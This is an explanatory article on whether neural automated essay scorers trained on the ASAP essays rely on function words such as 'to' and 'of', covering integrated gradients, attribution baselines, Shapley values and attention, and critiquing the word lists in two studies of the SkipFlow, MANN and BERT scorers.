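# How much do function words drive neural essay scores?

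## What is a neural essay scorer, and what is it meant to measure?

In automated essay scoring (AES), a computer program scores students' essays. The program is usually trained on essays that people have already scored. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) and *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) reported that words such as "to", "of" and "are" contributed more to the scores of one neural network than words that carry an essay's topic. In a second network, the words that contributed most were mostly topical.

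Automated essay scores count toward test results. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) notes that a program alone scores the essays in the Pearson Test of English, and that the GRE, an American test for graduate admission, combines a program's score with a human rater's.

### From words to a number

*A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (Taghipour and Ng, 2016) introduced one of the first scorers that needed no hand-chosen features. The scorer is simple enough to follow layer by layer.

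The program converts the essay to lower case and splits it into words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the 4,000 most frequent words in the training essays, and it replaces anything else, such as a rare technical term or a misspelling, with a single "unknown" token. Each vocabulary entry has its own vector of 50 numbers, which training adjusts. A common word like "of" therefore always has its own vector, while an unusual topic word may have to share the "unknown" one.

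The vectors then pass, in order, through a recurrent layer, which carries a running state from one word to the next. The best version used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which learned gates set how much of the old state survives each step. At every word $t$ the layer outputs a vector $h_t$ of 300 numbers that depends on that word and the words before it. An essay of 350 words yields 350 such vectors, and the next layer simply averages them. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the average, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

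$$s = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} h_t + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of words and $w$ the list of weights. The program stretches $s$ back to whatever scale the raters used.

Training needs a target, and the target is the human score, shrunk to the same range from 0 to 1. On a scale of 2 to 12, a rater's 8 becomes 0.6. If the network outputs 0.7, which would be a 9, the squared error is 0.01. Over $N$ training essays with human scores $s_i^*$ and predicted scores $s_i$, the quantity to reduce is

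$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - s_i^*)^2$$

An optimiser adjusts every weight in the network, including the word vectors, to reduce this error. Taghipour and Ng ran the network through the training essays 50 times and kept the version that agreed best with the raters on a separate set of essays. The network learns from only one score per essay. Nobody marks which parts of the essay raised or lowered that score, so the network can use any pattern in the words that reduces the error.

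The networks in the function-word studies do more elaborate processing between the input and the final score. SkipFlow (Tay and colleagues, 2018) compares the recurrent layer's states at different points in the essay to try to capture coherence. The memory-augmented neural network, or MANN (Zhao and colleagues, 2017), stores sample essays for each score level and compares each new essay with them. Singla and colleagues added a third scorer built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. They pooled BERT's output vectors and passed the result through a single final layer. They trained it on squared error too, and Parekh and colleagues describe the same training objective for SkipFlow and MANN.

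Earlier scorers used features that a person had chosen. In 1966 Ellis Page, whose paper started the field, scored 276 high-school essays with 32 such features and reached an adjusted correlation of 0.65 with the average human score. He called the features "proxes", or approximations, of "trins", the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about. For instance, the rarity of a writer's words can approximate apt word choice, because someone with a large vocabulary is more likely to find the exact word.

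Taghipour and Ng compared their network with a later program of this type, EASE, which had come third among 154 teams in a 2012 scoring contest. EASE used essay length, parts of speech, overlap with the wording of the question, and counts of short word sequences. The LSTM beat EASE, which gave the field a reason to switch to neural networks, but the switch made scores harder to explain. As Beigman Klebanov and Madnani point out, when a scorer is a regression on named features, anyone with access to it can see how much each feature added to a score. The features may still be poor ones, but a critic can see that EASE used length, for example, and object. A network that represents each word as 300 unnamed numbers has no such list of features, so researchers needed a separate explanation method to study the effect of words like "to" and "of".

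### The ASAP essays

That 2012 contest was the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which the Hewlett Foundation sponsored and the machine-learning site Kaggle ran. Its essays became the standard data for testing AES, and both function-word studies use them. Students in grades 7 to 10 wrote nearly 13,000 essays in response to eight prompts, and two raters scored each essay. The task descriptions below come from Mathias and Bhattacharyya's *ASAP++*, which added scores for separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. The counts come from Taghipour and Ng.

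| Writing prompt | Task | Type | Essays | Average words | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter to a newspaper on how computers affect people | Argumentative | 1,783 | 350 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Essay on censorship in libraries | Argumentative | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 |
| 3 | How the setting affects a cyclist in a given text | Reading comprehension | 1,726 | 150 | 0–3 |
| 4 | Why an author ended a given story as she did | Reading comprehension | 1,772 | 150 | 0–3 |
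| 5 | The mood of a given memoir | Reading comprehension | 1,805 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 6 | What made it hard to dock airships at the Empire State Building, from a given text | Reading comprehension | 1,800 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 7 | Story about a time someone was patient | Narrative | 1,569 | 250 | 0–30 |
| 8 | Story in which laughter plays a part | Narrative | 723 | 650 | 0–60 |

The eight tasks are rather different from one another. Half of them ask for a paragraph about a passage the student has just read. The score scales range from four possible values to sixty-one, and the smallest set has the longest essays. The text is also slightly unnatural because placeholders such as "@PERSON1" replace the real names students wrote, and a scorer has to treat them as words.

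### Agreement with the raters

Researchers on ASAP almost always report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of essays to which the rater gave score $i$ and the program score $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the number one would expect in that cell if the two sets of scores had nothing to do with each other but each score kept its overall frequency. With $N$ possible scores, each cell has the weight $W_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{N-1}\right)^2$. Multiplying every count by its weight and adding up the results gives the observed and the expected disagreement, and QWK compares the two:

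$$D_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}W_{ij}, \qquad D_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}W_{ij}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{obs}}}{D_{\text{exp}}}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is zero for an exact match and grows with the square of the difference between the two scores. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In an invented example, a rater scores ten essays from 1 to 3, giving three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. The weights are 0 for a match, 0.25 for a miss by one point and 1 for a miss by two. Scorer A matches the rater on eight essays and gives a 2 to the other two, which the rater scored 1 and 3. Scorer B also matches on eight, but gives a 3 to an essay the rater scored 1 and a 1 to an essay the rater scored 3. Scorer C gives every essay a 2.

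| Scorer | Exact matches | Weighted disagreement, observed | Weighted disagreement, expected | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.00 |

Plain accuracy does not distinguish A from B, and it gives C 40 per cent even though C does nothing. Mathias and Bhattacharyya prefer QWK for these two reasons.

On the usual measure, Taghipour and Ng's LSTM averaged 0.746 across the eight ASAP writing prompts, compared with 0.705 for the better version of EASE, and an average over many trained networks reached 0.761. The single LSTM's scores varied widely by prompt, with 0.818 on prompt 5 but only 0.594 on prompt 8. Singla and colleagues report 0.764 for SkipFlow, 0.74 for their BERT scorer and 0.78, the highest of the three, for MANN, the network that credited "to" and "of".

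QWK compares only two columns of scores, so two programs that output the same scores have the same QWK, even if one evaluates the argument and the other counts words. Counting words can plausibly produce decent scores. When Mathias and Bhattacharyya predicted how raters would judge the content of the reading-comprehension answers, measures of length were their most useful group of features.

Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the score in the training data but is not what the score should depend on. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a stricter definition: a shortcut adds information about the right answer during training but none once the model is in use. Their example is not about essays, but it shows that a model can rely on a shortcut and still do well on ordinary tests.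 They trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. On ordinary test problems its $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation it predicted, was 0.85. They then stretched the numerical values in the test problems in a way that could not affect how either algorithm performed, and $R^2$ fell to 0.23.

The usual ASAP test resembles the first of those two measurements. Taghipour and Ng trained on 60 per cent of the essays, tuned on 20 per cent and tested on the other 20 per cent, then rotated which essays were used for each step. The test essays answer the same question as the training essays and come from the same pool of students. If a habit of wording goes with high scores in the training essays, it very probably does in the test essays too, so a scorer that has learned it does better on the test.

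### Function words, content words and stopwords

Function words have a mainly grammatical role. They are mostly articles, pronouns, prepositions, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions. Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry the subject matter. Stopwords are words on a fixed list of very common words that text-processing programs often remove first. Most stopwords are function words, and writers on AES tend to use the two terms interchangeably. Parekh and colleagues, for example, call words such as "is", "was", "a", "about", "I" and "she" stopwords.

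The two categories do not coincide. In the sentence below, bold marks the function words and italics mark the words on the English stopword list that comes with NLTK, a widely used text-processing toolkit:

> **Although** ***the*** library **would** *have* ***the*** *same* books, ***we*** **could** ***not*** read ***them***.

Five of the thirteen words fall in one category and not in the other. "Although", "would" and "could" are function words that the list omits (it does contain "couldn't"). "Have" is the main verb here and "same" is an adjective, yet both are on the list. A list of spellings cannot distinguish this "have" from the auxiliary in "we have read them", and the same problem affects "do", one of the words that MANN credited most. Counts of stopwords and function words in the same essay can therefore differ noticeably. Neither category clearly includes the commas, quotation marks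 and apostrophes that a scorer also processes as tokens.

### What the score is supposed to mean

When Parekh and colleagues call "is" and "my" irrelevant, they mean irrelevant to a construct, which is the ability or characteristic a test is meant to measure (National Council on Measurement in Education, *Assessment Glossary*). The construct for an essay test is some version of writing ability, but people have never fully agreed on what that includes. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which 53 readers from different professions sorted 300 student essays by merit, with no definition of merit. The readers fell into five groups, which prioritised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. Rubrics grew out of findings like this. A high-scoring GRE "issue" essay typically takes a clear position, supports it with reasons or examples, organises the analysis well,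 uses varied sentences and effective vocabulary, and follows the conventions of standard written English.

Scores can fail a construct in two ways, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) traces to the work of the measurement theorist Messick. One is construct-irrelevant variance, which is difference between scores that comes from something other than the construct. For example, a student who pastes a second copy of her essay below the first has shown no more ability than before. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites an experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which this change moved a neural scorer's prediction by 0.93 points on average, on a scale of 1 to 6.

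Construct underrepresentation is the counterpart, in which the test leaves out part of what it should measure. If the rubric requires a well-organised argument, but a program would give an essay the same score with its paragraphs in any order, the score doesn't measure organisation. This is true even if everything the program does respond to is a good sign of writing ability. A scorer can have both faults, and a shortcut can cause both, because a network that gets a low error from surface wording has less error left to reduce by learning anything harder.

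Which features count as irrelevant depends on the test. Walsh and Ivan built a scorer for written answers about workplace and personal dilemmas. The answers were meant to measure skills like teamwork, so they wanted the scorer to ignore spelling, grammar and sentence structure. A writing test would normally give credit for all three. ASAP includes both writing tasks and reading-comprehension answers. The latter are closer to what Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe as scoring for content, where some grammatical errors are acceptable as long as the required information is there. Giving weight to function words might be defensible in an essay about library censorship, where fluent prose is part of the task, but much harder to defend in a paragraph about why airships could not dock at the Empire State Building.

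## How can a share of a score be assigned to a single word?

Whether a scorer gives function words too much weight depends partly on how one measures weight. Unlike a regression on named features, a neural scorer has no single coefficient for the weight of "the". The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes in response to a small change in one of the input numbers.

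However, the gradient at the finished essay can understate a word's influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Essay scorers have a milder version of this problem. The sigmoid at the end of Taghipour and Ng's network is only about a fifth as steep at a score of 0.95 as at 0.5, so every word in an essay would look less influential just because the essay's score is high.

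Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up the gradients along a whole path from an empty input to the real one. They call the method integrated gradients (IG), and both function-word studies use it. The result for each word is called its attribution.

### From an empty essay to the real one

To the network, an essay is a long list of numbers. With 50 numbers per word, a 350-word essay has 17,500 of them. Call this list $x$, and let $x'$ be a baseline, a list of the same length that stands for an essay with nothing in it. If $F$ is the scorer, the attribution of the $i$-th number is

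$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ marks the position on a straight line between the two inputs. The scorer receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the essay at $\alpha = 1$. With an all-zero baseline, all the word vectors scale up together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ each is half its normal size. A half-size vector usually doesn't correspond to any actual word, which is one reason for later objections to using IG on text. The integral is the average gradient over this path, and the factor in front is the change in the $i$-th number from baseline to essay.

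A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Parekh and colleagues report 20 to 50 "repetitions", presumably steps, as do Singla and colleagues, and both kept the error under 5 per cent.

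This still leaves 50 attributions per word. Adding them up gives a single attribution for the word, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes. If a word had a vector of only three numbers, with attributions of +0.05, −0.03 and +0.01, its attribution would be +0.03. Some researchers take the average instead, as in *HCDIR* (2023), a study of hateful online comments. Averaging keeps the words in the same order but divides each word's attribution by the number of entries in its vector, so the attributions no longer add up to a useful total.

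Each occurrence of a word gets its own attribution. An essay that uses "to" twelve times has twelve attributions for "to", which have to be combined to rank it against other words. If each "to" gets 0.01 and the only occurrence of "censorship" gets 0.05, "to" ranks first by total and "censorship" ranks first by average. Function words are the most frequent words in English, so ranking by total favors them most.

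### What the attributions add up to

IG has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness holds because, on each small step along the path, the change in the score is the sum of gradient times movement over all the input numbers. Adding up the steps gives the whole change from baseline to essay, and IG groups the same terms by input number. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. If the sum is far from $F(x) - F(x')$, the calculation needs more steps.

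The attributions add up to the essay's score only if the baseline scores zero. Parekh and colleagues and Singla and colleagues write that the attributions do add up to $F(x)$, because an empty essay should get zero under the scoring rubrics. (Their 5 per cent check uses the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's, which is correct whatever the baseline scores.) The argument from rubrics is weak, because the lowest possible score is 2 on ASAP prompt 1 and 1 on prompt 2. The rubric also matters little, because $F(x')$ is whatever the trained network outputs when it receives all zeros.

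This output is unlikely to be zero. A sigmoid never quite reaches zero. In *SkipFlow* (2017), the preprint that introduced that scorer, Tay and colleagues initially set the constant in the last layer to the mean expected score, so the output for an uninformative input starts well above the bottom of the scale. Training can change the constant, but nothing in the training objective requires an all-zero input to score zero. If an essay scored 0.7 and the baseline scored 0.5, the attributions would total 0.2. A word with an attribution of 0.02 would then account for a tenth of the difference from the baseline, not a tenth of the score.

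Measuring $F(x')$ takes one run of the network, and the result can depend heavily on which token fills the empty positions. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared two filler tokens in a language model with a sequence length of 100. The output was 0.07 with the "mask" token, which stands for a hidden word during pretraining, and 1.12 with the "padding" token, which fills out short texts.

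### A two-word example

Let $a$ be 1 if an essay contains "the" and 0 if it doesn't, let $b$ do the same for "library", and let an invented scorer compute

$$F = 2a + b + 4ab$$

The last term is a bonus for having both words. An essay with both scores 7, and an essay with neither scores 0, so the baseline is zero in both senses. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2 + 4b$, and with respect to $b$ it is $1 + 4a$. On the straight path both variables equal $\alpha$, so

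$$\text{IG}_{\text{the}} = \int_0^1 (2 + 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 4, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{library}} = \int_0^1 (1 + 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3$$

These sum to 7, as completeness requires. "The" gets its own 2 and half of the joint term, and "library" gets its own 1 and the other half. (With 10 steps instead of the exact integral, the results are 4.2 and 3.2, a total nearly 6 per cent too high. With 20 steps the error falls below 3 per cent.)

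Deleting "the" lowers the score by 6, from 7 to 1, because it removes the whole bonus as well as the word's own 2 points.

| | "the" | "library" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise when added to an empty essay | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Fall when deleted from the full essay | 6 | 5 | 11 |

All of the rows are correct. Deletion counts the bonus once for each word, so the drops add up to more than the score, while IG divides the bonus among the words. An IG attribution of 4 for "the" therefore doesn't mean that the essay would lose 4 points without it.

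"The" and "library" split the bonus equally because the term $4ab$ adds nothing unless both words are present, so the equal split also doesn't show that they are equally good evidence of anything. A real scorer may credit "the" mainly because of the nouns that follow it, but the attribution would still be a single number that doesn't show this dependence.

Changing the baseline changes the attributions even when the scorer and essay stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) demonstrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a product of two variables, and the same effect occurs in this example. If the baseline is an essay that already contains "the" but not "library", it scores 2 and the path changes only $b$, so "library" gets 5 and "the" gets 0. This is arguably a more natural comparison for a teacher, since almost every English essay contains "the", but the function-word studies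 compare each essay with one that has no words.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector as the baseline. They concede that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so the zero vector naturally represents a word of no importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the mask token for its own model, which learned in training to treat a mask as missing information. The paper adds that models trained only to predict the next word have no such token and have never learned to treat zeros as an absence.

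Both essay studies used a baseline of zeros. For MANN's stored sample essays, the baseline keeps the real values, so the attributions cover only the student's words. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) had done the same in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* with a network that answers questions about images, emptying the question but keeping the image. They also excluded questions where emptying the text didn't change the network's answer, because IG had no change to explain.

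### Positive and negative attributions

A word's attribution is positive if the word raised the score over the path from the baseline, and negative if it lowered it. A word at −0.30 moves the score as much as a word at +0.30 and far more than one at +0.02, even though it comes last in a list sorted from highest to lowest.

Sorted lists can therefore be confusing. Singla and colleagues rank words by signed attribution, so their "least attributed" words are the most negative ones, not the ones nearest zero. They also describe MANN's attributions as "lesser" for content words such as "shelves", "libraries" and "music", but all three are in their table of MANN's most negative attributions, which means that these words lowered the essays' scores.

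Signs also complicate measuring what share of a score comes from function words. Suppose four words in an essay matter: "to" at +0.40, "I" at −0.30, "censorship" at +0.35 and "shelf" at −0.05.

| | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Signed total | +0.10 (25%) | +0.30 (75%) |
| Total of absolute values | 0.70 (64%) | 0.40 (36%) |

Function words account for a quarter of the net score, but nearly two thirds of the total when word contributions are added up as absolute values. The absolute total seems the better measure of how much a scorer relies on function words, because large positive and negative effects can cancel out in the net score.

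A word with an attribution near zero can still affect the score. *HCDIR* suggests that removing such a word would probably change little, which is often true but fails for $F = 2a + 5b - 4ab$, where the last term lowers the score when both words are present. With both present, the score is 3, and IG gives "library" 3 and "the" exactly 0, because the positive effect of "the" early on the path cancels its negative effect later. Deleting "the" raises the score to 5.

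### Deletion, Shapley values and attention

The most direct alternative to IG is deletion, which means removing a word, or setting its vector to zero, and recording how far the score moves. This needs no gradients, and an essay of $n$ words takes only $n + 1$ runs of the network. Deletion measures only a word's effect when all the other words are present. If an essay makes the same point with two words and the scorer needs only one of them, deleting either alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, add that a score can also move because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data.

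Shapley values come from game theory, and many programmers know them through a family of methods called SHAP. If an essay's words are added to an empty page one at a time, the score changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In the first two-word example, "the" adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4. "Library" adds 1 or 5, for an average of 3. IG gives the same values here, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, IG credits the first input with the whole result, while the Shapley method gives each input half. They admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

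The amount of computation is a clearer difference. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the words, and a 350-word essay has about $10^{105}$ subsets. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results. Most of these subsets are essays with words missing at random, so the concern about unnatural text applies here too.

Attention weights look like the easiest option because some networks already compute them. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight and uses the weights to combine the vectors at those positions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied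 that those alternative weights did badly on a further diagnostic test, and so did not rule out attention as an explanation. Either way, attention weights have no sign and don't add up to a score. Bastings and Filippova point out another problem, which is that a vector may already contain information from neighbouring words when it reaches the attention layer, so the weight at the position of "of" may reflect other words too.

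Parekh and colleagues rejected attention because it covers only one route from a word to the score. In an LSTM, a word also affects the score through the running state, and IG includes that influence because the gradient covers the entire network. Singla and colleagues add that attention would have required changes to the scorers they wanted to test. IG works on a trained network without retraining. It also gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. The researchers also valued IG's completeness, which let them treat attributions roughly as points awarded to each word.

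They also had a precedent in Mudrakarta and colleagues, who tested whether IG's attributions matched the behaviour of their network for answering questions about images. Words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had the highest attributions, and nouns often had very low ones. Adding phrases built from high-attribution words, such as "in not a lot of words", to the start of the questions lowered accuracy from 61.1 per cent to between 31.7 and 35.5 per cent. Equally empty phrases made of low-attribution words, such as "answer this", lowered it only to between 49.8 and 55.7 per cent.

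## What did the studies find about function words and content words?

Parekh and colleagues used IG in the same way on essays and got a similar result for MANN, the scorer that credited "to" and "of". In SkipFlow, the words with the highest attributions included "offensive", "movies" and "censorship". A year later, Singla and colleagues added the BERT scorer and found that most of its attributions fell on markers that students had not written.

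The two studies are one line of work. Everyone who wrote the 2020 study also wrote the 2021 one, with one new co-author, and the word lists for MANN and SkipFlow differ in only four places. In 2023 the journal *Dialogue & Discourse* published a peer-reviewed version of the work by Singla and colleagues. It lists the first author as Yaman Kumar instead of Yaman Kumar Singla, so the same work can appear under either name in reference lists. Its abstract keeps the 2021 preprint's main conclusion that a few words determine the score without context. None of the three abstracts mentions function words. The function-word findings come from a few paragraphs and one table in the body of each preprint.

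### The three scorers

SkipFlow starts from the same design as Taghipour and Ng's network, an LSTM whose running states the program averages over the essay. *SkipFlow* adds a comparison between states a fixed distance apart. With a distance of 50, for example, the network would compare its state at the third word with its state at the 53rd, then the 53rd with the 103rd, and so on. For two states $a$ and $b$ it computes

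$$s(a,b) = \sigma\!\left(u \cdot f\big(a^{\top} M^{[1:k]}\, b + V[a,b] + c\big)\right)$$

$M$ has $k$ slices, and each slice takes a weighted sum of the products of every number in $a$ with every number in $b$. $V$ adds a weighted sum of the numbers in $a$ and $b$, $c$ is a constant, and $f$ is a curve such as tanh. $u$ combines the $k$ results into one number, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid as before. The network joins all the numbers produced this way to the averaged state, and two more layers turn the result into a score. Tay and colleagues called these numbers "neural coherence features", but the network learns only from the essay's score, so they may not measure coherence.

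Both function-word studies liken MANN's store of sample essays to a rubric. A word in a new essay can presumably raise the score by making the essay more like the stored essays that raters scored highly.

The BERT scorer splits unusual words into pieces and adds markers at the start and end of each essay. Singla and colleagues also tried fine-tuning BERT, which means adjusting its weights on the essays, and found no significant difference in the results. This suggests their main version left those weights alone and trained only the final layer. If so, the way BERT spreads influence among words and markers comes more from its pretraining than from anything the raters did.

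Parekh and colleagues rebuilt SkipFlow and MANN from the official code, but the QWKs they report (0.764 and 0.78) appear to be those published for the original models. It is therefore a little uncertain how well the rebuilt scorers agreed with the raters.

Singla and colleagues tested three scorers on about 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP writing prompts, for a total of 24 combinations of scorer and prompt. Both studies include word lists for only one prompt, the essay on censorship in libraries (prompt 2).

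### The word lists

These are the lists from the 2021 preprint, with content words in bold.

| Scorer | Top positive | Top negative | Mostly unattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANN | to, of, are, comma, **children**, do, apostrophe, we | i, **shelf**, by, **shelves**, **libraries**, **music**, a | t, you, the, **think**, **offensive**, from, my |
| SkipFlow | of, **offensive**, **movies**, **censorship**, is, our | the, i, to, in, that, do, a, or, be | it, be, but, their, from, dont, one, what |
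| BERT | full stop, the, to, and, quotation mark, was, "caps", start marker | i, end marker, **said**, a, in, **time**, one | @, "1", and, comma, my, **patient** |

The table lists only words, not their attributions. The studies also don't explain how they combined a word's many occurrences across essays into a single place on a list. Some words appear in two lists for the same scorer. In the 2020 version, MANN's mostly unattributed list included "I" and "the", which were also among its most negative words, and "you", which was also among its most positive. The 2021 version removes these three overlaps, but "be" still appears twice for SkipFlow and "and" twice for BERT. A word could plausibly qualify for both lists if it had a strong effect in a few essays and almost none in the rest.

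### MANN

The claim about function words is strongest for MANN. Five of its eight top positive entries are function words, two are punctuation marks, and the only content word is "children". (The apostrophe and the unattributed "t" probably come from words like "don't", which the program splits up. Some of the credit for "do" may come from there too.)

Parekh and colleagues go further and conclude that stopwords are "much more important" to MANN than words relevant to the construct. The negative list doesn't support this, because four of its seven words are topic words, and words that lower a score are still important to MANN. The result arguably reflects worse on MANN than the studies' wording suggests, since a student writing about censorship in libraries seems to lose credit for mentioning libraries. But the question is about libraries and taking material off the shelves, so every student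 has those words available, and using them is weak evidence of ability.

The examples in the text of Parekh and colleagues' 2020 paper match its table poorly. The text gives "is", "was", "a", "as", "about", "I", "my" and "she" as words with stronger attributions, but the table has "a" and "I" among the most negative words and "my" among the mostly unattributed ones, and it doesn't include the other five. The text's examples of weakly attributed content words, such as "appointment", "exercise" and "coach", sound like they come from stories about patience, the topic of prompt 7. The text may describe MANN on a different prompt from the one in the table, which would be mild evidence that the pattern isn't limited to prompt 2. Singla and colleagues replaced these examples with words from the table, but they still name "you" as strongly attributed even though they moved it out of the positive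 list.

Some content words do have positive attributions in MANN. Parekh and colleagues tested it on 15 nonsense essays from the BABEL generator, a program that strings obscure words into grammatical sentences. "Establishment", "celebration" and "demonstration" had positive attributions, while "forbearance", "legerdemain" and "propinquity" had negative ones. This suggests that in MANN the familiarity of a word may matter as well as its grammatical class, but the essays are unlike anything in the training data, so they aren't a good guide to ordinary essays. Singla and colleagues later describe this as a result for "the models", although Parekh and colleagues reported it for MANN in 2020 and noted that SkipFlow behaved differently.

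The sign of a word's attribution in MANN can also change from essay to essay. Parekh and colleagues connect this with essay length, and add that a word keeps the same sign overall within a single essay. A word's value in MANN therefore isn't fixed, but depends on something else about the essay. Both studies found that attributions barely changed when they shuffled the sentences, but a scorer can ignore word order and still treat a word differently depending on which other words are present, or how many. So "to" could lower the score of some essays even though it is in MANN's top positive list.

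### SkipFlow

Singla and colleagues describe SkipFlow's top words as mostly relevant to the construct. Four of the seven words in the 2020 list were content words. The 2021 list drops "material", leaving three content words and three function words, so "mostly" is now too strong. Still, SkipFlow clearly doesn't credit function words almost exclusively, the way MANN does.

SkipFlow's negative list is more surprising, because all nine words in it are function words. "To" and "do" are among the words that raise MANN's scores most and among the words that lower SkipFlow's scores most, even though both scorers learned from the same essays and agree with the raters about equally well. Adding the positive and negative lists together gives 15 entries for each scorer:

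| Scorer | Function words | Content words | Punctuation, markers and placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANN | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| SkipFlow | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| BERT | 8 | 2 | 5 |

SkipFlow, the supposed exception, has the most function words of the three by this count. The exact numbers are weak evidence, though, because the negative attributions could be far smaller than the positive ones.

 The lists do suggest that function words can matter to SkipFlow's scores without being what it rewards.

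SkipFlow's attributions for content words don't follow an obvious logic either. In the essay that Parekh and colleagues display, "materials" and "censored" had positive attributions, "books" and "magazines" had negative ones every time they appeared, and "library" had none. The researchers looked for a pattern in the signs and found none.

They also found that SkipFlow's attributions stop after roughly the first 30 per cent of the essay, or the first three or four lines, while MANN's are spread over the whole essay. SkipFlow's design gives early words some advantage, because each word affects every later running state and the final average includes all these states. But this advantage should shrink gradually over the essay, so it doesn't explain a cut-off at 30 per cent.

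If the cut-off is real, SkipFlow's top words come mainly from introductions. That weakens the case that it rewards relevant content, because students often begin by restating the question. In a small trial with a testing company, Singla and colleagues noticed that test-takers often started or ended their answers by repeating part of the question. A scorer that credits "offensive" and "censorship" in the opening lines may be crediting the restatement, and it would miss an argument that starts in the second paragraph.

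Another 2020 result suggests that the cut-off is less absolute. Parekh and colleagues inserted false statements such as "the world is flat" into essays and checked how many of the inserted words ranked in the top 20 per cent by attribution. For both scorers, about 70 per cent did when the statement came at the beginning and about 30 per cent did when it came at the end. If words near the end received no attribution in SkipFlow, hardly any of them should have ranked that high. The drop from 70 to 30 per cent also suggests that position matters in MANN, despite the conclusion in both studies that attributions depend mostly on which words an essay contains.

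### BERT

Singla and colleagues report that most of BERT's attributions in their example essay fell on the start and end markers, and they note that Kovaleva and colleagues saw something similar in BERT in 2019. The start marker is in the positive list and the end marker is in the negative list, so their effects may partly cancel out. Both markers are identical in every essay, so they can't explain on their own why one essay scores higher than another. They can only do so in combination with the student's words, and the attributions don't show which words.

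Singla and colleagues observe that, among the entries students wrote, BERT "focuses more on stop-words". This is a fair description of the positive list, which has "the", "to", "and" and "was" but no content words. The claim is weaker than the one for MANN because, for BERT, function words rank below the markers.

The BERT row may also belong to a different writing prompt. "Patient" fits prompt 7, which asks for a story about patience, better than it fits essays about library censorship. "Said", "time", "was" and the quotation mark would fit a story too. "Caps", "@" and "1" are pieces of placeholders like "@CAPS1". If the row does come from prompt 7, the table doesn't compare BERT with the other scorers on the same essays. Giving credit for quotation marks and "was" would also be easier to defend, since stories need dialogue and usually use the past tense.

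Despite all these differences, "I" and "a" are in the negative lists of all three scorers. No word is in all three positive lists.

### What share of the score?

Neither preprint compares the total attribution of function words with that of content words. The lists don't show which total is larger, because a few function words make up a large part of any essay, while the content is spread over many different words. Suppose eight function words each contribute 0.02 to an essay's score, and 100 content words each contribute 0.003. The function words would take the first eight places on the list, but their total would be 0.16, compared with 0.30 for the content words.

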